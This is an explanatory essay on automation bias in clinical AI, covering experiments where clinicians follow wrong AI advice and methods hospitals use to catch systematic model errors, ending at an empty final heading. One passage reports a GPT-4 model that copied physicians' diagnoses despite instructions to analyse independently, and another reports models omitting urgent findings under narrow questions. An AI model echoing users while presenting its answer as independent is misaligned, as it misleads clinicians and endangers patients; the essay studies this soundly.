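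Suppose an AI fails to mark a cancer on a mammogram. A radiologist who would have recalled the woman if reading alone sees no marks and calls the images normal. The hospital's records then contain two normal results, as they would for a healthy woman. The cancer may be diagnosed a year later, but nobody can tell from the records whether the radiologist would have found it without the AI. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers know the right answer and control what the AI shows.

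### Experiments with wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues published an influential early experiment in 2023. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides the next step in a woman's care. They believed a new AI was suggesting the categories. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

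*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right rating, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

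These figures don't show how often radiologists follow wrong advice in a clinic. The AI was simulated, no patient depended on the answers, and three in ten suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez considers far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The table also compares scores after right advice with scores after wrong advice, not with scores for unaided reading. If the right suggestions helped, the radiologists would have scored below 80% unaided, and wrong advice lowered their scores by less than the gap in the table.

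Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested subtler errors in a Milan experiment, reported in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of a real AI's recommendations by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists followed about a third of the altered recommendations, and the least experienced were the most susceptible.

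Pathologists seem to have been harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases the experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong advice. If that 7% refers to all consultations, the contrast with Milan is smaller than it looks, because a third of the altered 30% there is about 10% of all cases. Time pressure did not make the pathologists' reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

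Clinicians also follow wrong advice from people. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice, two pieces of which were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy just as much under either label. A radiologist who expresses distrust of AI may therefore still follow its advice.

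In that experiment, 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% rejected neither. The researchers conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible, but the result is close to what chance alone would produce. If every radiologist had an even chance of rejecting each piece, a quarter would reject both and a quarter would reject neither. To identify its most susceptible radiologists, a department would need to test each one on many more wrong answers.

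### When the AI misses a cancer

A radiologist can examine a region that the AI has marked, but has no particular place to check when the AI has marked nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared the two situations in the mammography experiment on which Clauser commented, using a commercial AI and cameras that tracked where readers looked. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 mammograms with cancer and had wrongly marked 14 of the 20 from healthy women.

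| Type of AI error | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | Readers' median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Marked a healthy woman | Readers' median specificity | 21% | 39% |

Even a false AI mark may help a reader see that a woman is healthy. In one case that AuntMinnie describes, the AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read it without the AI, but only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured readers about a shadow that had worried them before.

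If so, both results arose because readers took little or no suspicion from the AI as evidence that the woman was healthy, which helped when she was and did harm when she had cancer. Alternatively, readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, since they all read without AI first and recalled fewer women in both groups of cases with it. In that case, they would also have missed more of the 26 cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

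Hall quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. The eye-tracking data support this only weakly. On cancers the AI missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.47 points per second without AI and 0.44 with it, a fall of about 6%, whereas sensitivity fell by almost half. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. If so, telling readers to search the whole image would not solve the problem.

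Another eye-tracking study found a similar shift in attention but a better result. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI spent more time on the regions it marked and less on the rest of the breast. RSNA's press release on the study (2025) says they also detected cancer more accurately. Looking less at unmarked tissue saves effort when the AI is right but is dangerous when it is wrong, so the net effect depends on how often each happens.

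In the earlier screening example, 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, so an AI with 90% sensitivity misses 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women. If readers find 39% of those missed cancers instead of 71%, they find about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, or about one fewer per 5,000. The AI marks the other 5.4 cancers, and its marks would make up for the loss if they raised readers' detection of those cancers by about 4 percentage points. An AI can therefore make readers much worse at catching the cancers it misses and still help them find more cancers in total. The drop from 71% to 39% comes from a small test set with an unusual number of AI errors, so the drop in a clinic could be quite different.

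Taib's team advises manufacturers to set their thresholds so that the AI misses as few cancers as possible, because readers may dismiss false marks. But a lower threshold usually adds marks, and readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none. Readers also didn't dismiss most false alarms, since they wanted to recall about 60% of the healthy women the AI had wrongly marked (a specificity of 39%).

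The AI could also report how reliable its reading of a particular mammogram is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* (Hall, 2026) describes such a system, presented at the RSNA's annual conference. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of negative results were correct. In ordinary screening, more than 99% of women don't have breast cancer, so the test cases must have included far more cancers than usual. To show that the system reduces automation bias, researchers would have to give readers wrong AI results with and without the reliability estimate and compare how many they caught.

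### Before or after the clinician's own judgement

If clinicians copy wrong answers because they see them too early, a hospital could ask for their opinion before showing them the AI's. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw the AI's suggestion with the image. The others gave a diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. To equalise the effort, the researchers had the AI-first group decide twice as well, the second time with the suggestion hidden.

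When the AI was wrong, physicians who had seen its answer first did worse. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, adds that physicians deferred to the AI especially strongly when its suggestion came first with an explanation written by a language model.

In Milan, it made almost no difference whether radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before or after deciding. They followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations in the first case and 33.9% in the second, AuntMinnieEurope reports. The second figure is more worrying because it measures how often radiologists gave up a correct first impression.

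Order can also matter in the opposite direction. In a randomised trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs. Those who saw the model's answer first scored 85% on average, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

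These results are compatible because in the trial, the model alone scored higher than physicians using conventional resources, so physicians who relied on it usually gained. The skin experiment isolated cases where the AI was wrong, so relying on it could only hurt. Showing the AI's answer first may therefore raise average accuracy while making its errors harder to catch. Even among the physicians who answered first, consulting the model lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases, though it raised it in 52.

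In the trial, the model also copied the physicians, although its instructions told it to analyse the case before considering their view. Its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. A physician who asks such a model for a second opinion may take its agreement as confirmation when it has only repeated the physician's own mistake.

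Hospitals can avoid both kinds of copying by running the model on the patient's information alone and hiding its answer until the clinician has recorded their own.

Clinicians do not always defer to an AI that reads first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readings made after an AI's first reading with those made after a person's. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. This AI was as sensitive as the human first readers but less specific, so many of its errors were probably false alarms, which a second reader can check by looking at the suspect region. The result is weaker evidence that second readers would catch cancers the AI misses. Overall accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%).

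### Explanations of language-model advice

A physician might catch a language model's wrong diagnosis by finding a flaw in the reasons it gives. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats of GPT-4 advice with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan, either without AI or with advice in one of these formats. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

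| Format of the advice | Model's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, possibly chance | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points, possibly chance | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

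Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the higher one for those with an incorrect explanation.

The last column shows that radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. This doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Part of the gain came from the model being right more often when it reasoned step by step. On the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning were correct 94.0% of the time and those who saw the list 95.8%. This comparison leaves out the cases on which the formats differed most, so it can't rule out some benefit from the reasoning.

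The poor result for the ranked list is more surprising, because physicians learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. A list that already contains alternatives may make a radiologist think someone has already weighed them. But the list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, compared with four for step-by-step reasoning, and radiologists may have got some of the additional cases wrong on their own too.

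Whether an explanation helps depends partly on who reads it. Xu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. With a language-model explanation, the AI's answer raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong. Without an explanation, the changes were 8.6 and 14.6 points. The lead author said in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner.

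Wrong advice affected the primary care physicians less, and it did not lower their accuracy when it came with a language-model explanation. But their task was so difficult that, without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, which left little room for wrong advice to lower their accuracy. Medical students given the same task deferred more to the AI's errors.

Wrong AI answers also mislead trainee radiologists, on a task they perform better. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* reports that residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of assessments when a language model's estimate of cancer risk was sound and 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Early-stage residents accounted for most of the drop. Even physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI reasoned less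 accurately when a model gave them wrong advice.

A different kind of explanation worked better in Milan. When the AI showed which parts of the image had influenced its recommendation, the radiologists followed about 17% of the altered recommendations, half the usual rate. An expert can compare a highlighted region with the image, but checking a fluent paragraph may take nearly as much work as making the diagnosis. The study included only six radiologists at one centre, so the result needs repeating.

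### Errors that clinicians and AI share

Even a clinician who never copies the AI will miss some of its errors, because some cases are difficult for both. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 10% of cancers. Out of 1,000 cancers, the AI misses 100.

- If their errors are independent, the radiologist misses 10% of those 100, so both miss 10 of the 1,000, or 1%.
- If they miss exactly the same cancers, both miss 100, or 10%. The second reader then adds nothing.

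Most pairs fall somewhere between. If *p* is the share that each misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, then:

share missed by both = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10% and *r* is 0.3, the radiologist and the AI are both wrong in 3.7% of cases, almost four times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Each is as accurate as before, so testing them separately would not reveal the increase.

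Automation bias makes readers miss more of the cancers that the AI misses, even though the images are no harder to read. Of the cancers that the AI missed in the eye-tracking experiment, readers missed about 29% when they worked alone and 61% when they worked with the AI. If those rates applied to the 100 cancers that the AI misses in the example, the number missed by both would rise from 29 to 61.

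In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals measure how often clinicians and a language model are wrong on the same cases before they adopt the model. Clinicians would diagnose a set of past or current cases without the model, the model would diagnose the same cases, and experts would establish the right answers. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinicians are wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0% and both in 1.5%. The clinicians' total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), which is about half the 1.5% in the example.

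The researchers suggest rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds a preset limit, such as 1.2 times the overlap expected if errors were independent. That limit would be hard to apply because independent errors would produce only about seven shared mistakes in 1,000 cases, and chance can easily change such a small number. The researchers calculate that a clinician and model with independent errors would pass an audit of 1,000 cases only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases 60% of the time.

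The limit may also rule out useful models. In the example, the model is right in 8.0 of the 9.5 cases per 100 that clinicians get wrong, so it could help with 84% of their errors despite the overlap. But clinicians would have to recognise when it was right, and an audit in which they never see its answers can't test whether they do. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model.

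Evidence is mixed on how much clinicians' and AI's errors naturally overlap. Amoei's team cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which language models' errors were more like one another's than like physicians'. This favours pairing a model with a person over pairing it with a second model. The team also cites research showing that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists tend to be difficult for AI too. To the team's knowledge, no hospital has published an audit of the overlap between its own clinicians' errors and a language model's.

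### Findings that a model leaves out

An AI answer can be accurate but omit the most important finding. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology scenarios that each combined a lung nodule with a more urgent finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can quickly kill. Shin gave every scenario to four language models with different instructions. When asked to report all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the urgent one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, two versions of GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% and 9% of scenarios, and two Claude models did so in 48% and 53%.

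The models could evidently recognise the danger, since they reported it when given an open instruction. They may have left it out otherwise because they were only doing what the user asked, but Shin argues that people overlook things for the same reason. In a well-known experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted, although many had looked straight at it. In another study that Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

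A narrow question can cause a clinician and a model to miss the same finding. A radiologist concerned about a nodule asks the model about the nodule, receives a thorough answer and has no reason to suspect that it leaves out a collapsed lung. A competent colleague would usually mention the collapsed lung whatever the question was, and a clinician may expect the same of the software.

The scenarios were written descriptions, so a physician who read one would have seen the urgent finding in the text. An omission is harder to notice when the model has read the scan or a long record and the physician sees only its summary. Across the seven models that Shin tested, the effect ranged from minimal to complete, and one leading model reliably reported the danger despite the narrow instruction. All four models in the nodule test predate the strongest systems of late 2026.

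Shin had a separate model review the case with an open-ended instruction, and it restored every omitted finding in 24 scenarios. Such a check turns an unflagged omission into a disagreement between two outputs, which a clinician can then settle. In a hospital, the check would probably also report many harmless findings, and if it reported too many, clinicians might start to dismiss them as they dismiss drug alerts.

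### Missed cancers in a large trial

The experiments show that clinicians often fail to notice wrong AI answers, but they don't show that patients fare worse with AI. The largest test of whether patients do is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard double reading. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The rate of interval cancers, which include those that both the AI and the radiologists overlooked, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that over-reliance caused more missed cancers overall.

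MASAI does not show that radiologists caught the AI's errors. The additional cancers the AI found may have outnumbered those that radiologists missed but would have caught without it. Clinicians can also ignore a model that is right. Sánchez reviews a trial with 50 physicians in which GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on complex written cases. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, hardly more than the 74% scored by those who could not.

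The evidence on unflagged errors favours the researchers who doubt human vigilance, more clearly than the evidence on flagged cases did. When using an AI, readers with many years' experience missed cancers they had found without it, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention would predict. The defenders of clinician review are right that independent judgement can expose an error, but only if the clinician forms that judgement before seeing the AI's answer and then keeps to it, which the Milan radiologists often did not do. Automated checks can supplement the clinician, as Shin's second model did, but they will also miss errors they share with the system they check. None of these experiments gave clinicians a way to learn that an error was recurring across patients.

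## Whether people or automated thresholds find systematic model errors

A physician who sees the results of many treatment decisions might learn that an AI keeps making the same mistake. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested this.

In the first, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each saw 60 invented patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

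The labels were wrong, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, a difference of 50 percentage points. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
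|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' decisions made the labels in the first experiment look right. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered, about 19 of 30 compared with 14 of 30 in the other group. Treated patients recovered equally often in both groups, but a physician had to compare them separately from untreated patients to discover the error.

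In the second experiment, about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group. To discover that the drug was useless, physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but they may instead have counted recoveries after treatment. They saw about 16 such recoveries among the "highly sensitive" patients and 8 among the others. Physicians who gave more doses also tended to rate the drug as more effective. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, which arises when people often give a treatment and patients often recover anyway.

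Sixty patients provide little evidence, however. In the first experiment, the typical physician treated 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, so the difference between the two recovery rates had a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, and some trust in the labels was reasonable. The ratings of 68 and 47 in the second experiment are harder to excuse, because comparing all treated patients with all untreated ones would have shown a difference around zero, with a margin of error of only about 23 points.

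Software could have settled the question about the labels by pooling the records of all 105 physicians' patients, which no single physician had. Pooling would have reduced the margin of error from 28 points to less than 3.

Unlike in normal practice, the physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and nothing about the disease, which the researchers had invented. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible under those conditions. However, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. The team had found the same pattern among members of the public without attributing the labels to an AI, so the difficulty may lie in how people learn from any label.

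### Explanations of biased models

Earlier researchers hoped that explanations would expose biased models. In a 2023 experiment in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points if a heat map showed which parts of the image had influenced the model. The difference between these two drops could be due to chance.

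Each clinician saw only a few biased predictions, so the experiment tested whether an explanation could reveal a fault immediately. It did not test whether clinicians would recognise a pattern over months.

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested several standard explanation methods on image models they had trained to rely on irrelevant features, such as a tag in the picture or a blurred background. The methods were ineffective when users did not already know which feature to look for, especially when it was hard to see, like the blur. Some also falsely showed sound models relying on such features. Explanations are thus a poor way to discover unknown faults, though they may confirm a suspected one.

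Explanations also added little when the model had not been deliberately biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map could be due to chance.

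### The sepsis alerts of 2020

Hospital staff sometimes notice that a model has gone wrong. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from its Epic sepsis model after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first patient with COVID-19 three to four weeks earlier. According to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the university's committee for clinical AI decided to pause the alerts.

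Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against the records of four health systems, including Michigan's. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then, but daily alerts still rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

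The episode became a standard example of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the patients it is now used on. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says that clinicians who use AI are "generally responsible for identifying and reporting emerging problems", and asks whether they are prepared to do so. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend a governance committee that includes people who know the software and how clinicians use it, and that works with the developers on a checklist and continuous monitoring.

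The nurses succeeded under favourable conditions. The fault developed within weeks and produced more alerts, which interrupted their work many times a day. They also had a committee with the power to switch the alerts off.

The same model had a worse fault that caused no interruptions. The Michigan test, which found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, used hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, so this fault predated the pandemic. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but only 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had learned to recognise clinicians' suspicion, so a nurse who saw an alert for a patient already under investigation would probably have thought it was working.

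A slow decline is also difficult to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. About 11 of every 100 patients had sepsis. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more sepsis case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008 to 2010. Staff might notice the extra false alarms, but they are unlikely to attribute one more missed case per 100 patients to a change in the software.

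### A control chart for disagreements

A control chart is a simple automated threshold that factories have long used to monitor production. Staff measure how often something normally happens, calculate how far the monthly count should vary by chance, and investigate when it falls outside that range. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists override rates among the measures that hospitals track after they introduce an AI system, and a control chart can alert staff when such a rate moves outside its expected range.

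Suppose radiologists and an AI read 1,000 scans a month and normally disagree on 3% of them. If *n* is the number of scans and *p* the normal disagreement rate, the usual limits are three standard deviations above and below the expected count:

limits = *n* × *p* ± 3 × √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

The expected count is 30 and the standard deviation is 5.4, so the limits are about 46 and 14. A month with 47 or more disagreements triggers an investigation. The table shows how quickly a lasting rise would trigger one.

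| True disagreement rate | Expected disagreements per month | Chance of an alarm in any month | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (no change) | 30 | 0.2% | About 40 years |
| 4% | 40 | 15% | About 7 months |
| 5% | 50 | 69% | About 6 weeks |
| 6% | 60 | 97% | About a month |

A radiologist who reads 10 of these scans a month could not notice the disagreement rate rising from 3% to 5%. The expected number of disagreements would go from 3.6 a year to 6. Even a careful personal tally would not help much, because chance alone would produce six or more disagreements in about one year in six at the 3% rate.

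The chart is slower to detect a rise from 3% to 4%. A department could lower the limit to two standard deviations, or about 41 disagreements, but it would then have more false alarms. It could also add up small excesses over several months, so that a run of counts in the high thirties triggers an alarm even if no single month crosses the limit. With either method, someone has to decide how many wasted investigations to accept in exchange for an earlier warning.

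#### The chart applied to the sepsis alerts

Wong and colleagues' published figures allow a rough test of whether a control chart would have found the sepsis problem before the nurses did. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, an average of 9.0% of patients had an alert each day, and alerts averaged 921 a day. In the table, each week's daily average is a single sample, and the limits are set at three standard deviations.

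| Week | Share of patients with an alert | Limit | Alerts per day | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First COVID-19 case | 9% | 10% | 921 | 1,012 |
| One week later | 11% | 10% | 911 | 1,012 |
| Two weeks later | 15% | 10% | 1,042 | 1,012 |
| Three weeks later | 21% | 10% | 1,363 | 1,012 |

A chart of the share of patients with alerts would have raised an alarm one week after the first case. A chart of the number of alerts would have taken another week, because the falling number of hospital patients hid the rise in that share. Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week, so either chart might have given one to three weeks' warning.

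This probably makes the charts look more effective than they would have been in practice. The figures combine 24 hospitals, and one average-sized hospital would not have crossed the limit for the share of patients until the second week after the first case. Because patients stay for several days, one patient can raise the count repeatedly, so realistic limits would be wider. Someone would also have had to choose this measure before the pandemic.

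An alarm would not have been enough for the committee to decide whether to switch the alerts off. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed an alert. They did not measure the model's accuracy. The nurses' complaints showed that the extra alerts were a burden on the wards, which the alert counts alone did not show.

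### What a disagreement chart misses

Limits on total disagreements can miss a large increase within a small group of scans. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 monthly scans come from a new scanner, and the rate at which the AI and the radiologists disagree on those scans rises from 3% to 30%. Total disagreements would rise only from 30 to about 35, well within the limits.

A separate chart for the scanner would probably find the problem. With an upper limit of about 3 disagreements a month, it would raise an alarm in 96% of months at the new rate. But with so few scans, it would also raise a false alarm in about 2% of normal months. A department that kept 50 such charts, one for each scanner, site or patient group, would get about one false alarm a month.

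Somebody must also think of the right group of cases to monitor. At the Mayo Clinic, a chart for each type of scanner would have shown where the artery algorithm's failures clustered, but staff would still have had to trace them to the large, thinly sliced images.

A disagreement chart misses the AI errors that clinicians accept. Suppose the AI's error rate rises from 3% to 5%, and radiologists who used to reject every error now accept two in five. They still reject 3% of the AI's readings, so the chart stays flat while 2% of patients receive a wrong result. A count below the chart's lower limit should also prompt an investigation, because a fall in disagreement may reflect automation bias, as it may have with the lung-clot alerts.

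A control chart misses faults that were there from the start, because it compares each month with the baseline and detects only changes. The sepsis model depended on clinicians' suspicion in every period, so that weakness would have been part of the baseline. A gradual decline can also go undetected if the hospital recalculates its baseline every year.

The count also does not show who is wrong. At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, Hugh Harvey, a radiologist at Guy's and St Thomas' in London, suggested one way to find out (Carey, 2026, *ECR*). If every radiologist in a department consistently disagrees with the AI, the problem is probably the AI, but if only one does, it may be that radiologist. This is a sensible first step, but the one who disagrees might also be the only one who still checks the AI's answers carefully. A blind rereading of some of that radiologist's cases could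 settle the matter.

### Drift detection on inputs

Software can also check a model's input data for changes. It might compare this month's patient ages, scanner types, laboratory values or image brightness with those of a reference period, and raise an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount. This comparison doesn't require a diagnosis or a clinician's opinion, so the alarm can come before anyone has made a mistake. It also works when clinicians have stopped disagreeing with the AI.

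*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of clinical AI after development. Several support this kind of monitoring. Subasri and colleagues (2025) linked harmful shifts to hospital type, route of admission, patients' ages, changes in laboratory tests and the pandemic. Kore and colleagues (2024) found that clinically meaningful drift could occur without any obvious fall in overall performance, so a hospital that tracked only average accuracy would have missed it.

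A model's inputs can change without hurting its performance. Schinkel and colleagues monitored a model for blood cultures, which are tests for bacteria in the blood, and its performance stayed stable although the clinical context changed. In such a case, an alarm based only on inputs would lead staff to investigate a model that still works. A model's predictions can also become wrong while its inputs barely change, for example if a disease becomes more common among patients who otherwise look the same.

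The performance measure a hospital tracks also matters. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients from low to high risk, and calibration is how well its stated risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk each and 10 of them fall ill, its stated risks are accurate for that group. If an epidemic doubles everyone's risk, 20 fall ill and the stated risks are half the true ones, but the model may still rank patients in the right order, leaving its discrimination unchanged. In a study included in the review, Chi and colleagues found that calibration worsened while discrimination stayed relatively stable.

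### When the AI changes the outcomes

Comparing predictions with patient outcomes seems to be the most reliable check, but clinicians act on the predictions, which can make the model look more or less accurate than it is.

A useful model can appear to fail when staff act on its warnings. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and staff prevent half of those deteriorations. Only 20 flagged patients then deteriorate, so the share of flags that look correct falls from 40% to 20%. According to El Arab and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues showed that this feedback can make a successful model appear to get worse, and that monitoring that accounts for it can prevent harmful retraining. Otherwise, a hospital might retrain the model on those outcomes as if the patients whom staff rescued had never been at risk.

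A harmful model can also appear to succeed. In *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues (2025) warn that false positives can look like true ones when a prediction causes its own outcome. If a model wrongly rates a patient as certain to die and the doctors limit treatment, the patient may die and the prediction will appear correct. A mild form of this problem occurred in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, where the physicians' decisions produced more recoveries in the group the AI had favoured.

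One remedy is to run the model silently, recording its predictions but hiding them from staff. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe a plan to do this for six months with a Singaporean score that predicts which emergency patients are likely to die. Triage nurses would never see the score, so it could not influence the outcomes. Silent running can expose a fault before it affects any patient. In a 2022 study that El Arab and colleagues include, a model for a kidney condition in children performed markedly worse in its first silent trial than in earlier tests.

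Running a model silently is harder to justify once staff depend on it, because hiding a useful warning could harm patients. A hospital could still run each new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks and compare their outputs before switching.

### Checking one model with another

A hospital could have a second model read every case that the first model reads and track how often the two models disagree. This disagreement rate would not depend on clinicians' attention, and it would cover cases that the first model and the radiologist both called normal. If an upgrade to the image-processing software affected only one of the models, the rate would jump even if every radiologist had begun to accept the first model's answers.

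The second model is useful only to the extent that it fails differently from the first. If the upgrade affects both in the same way, they will continue to agree. There is reason to expect this with language models, particularly if a hospital buys both from one supplier, because their errors have been found to resemble one another's more than they resemble physicians' errors. The two models can also begin to disagree more often because the second has changed, which is one reason to have clinicians check a random sample of cases, as in the proposal for AI judges.

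Random samples have a wider use because they include cases that nobody has flagged. If experts reread 100 random cases a month and the AI is wrong in 3% of them, they will find about three errors. A rise to 5% would add only two, too few to distinguish from chance in a single month. Over a year, the expected number of errors would rise from 36 to 60, which is a clear signal. Experts would learn little from the same 1,200 readings about a fault confined to one scanner in fifty, because only about 24 of the cases would come from that scanner.

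Shin's second model restored findings that the first had left out, but it was tested on invented scenarios, one case at a time. This does not show whether a second model would detect a fault that develops over months in a working hospital. Testing that would require dated records from before and after a known fault.

### What hospitals do in practice

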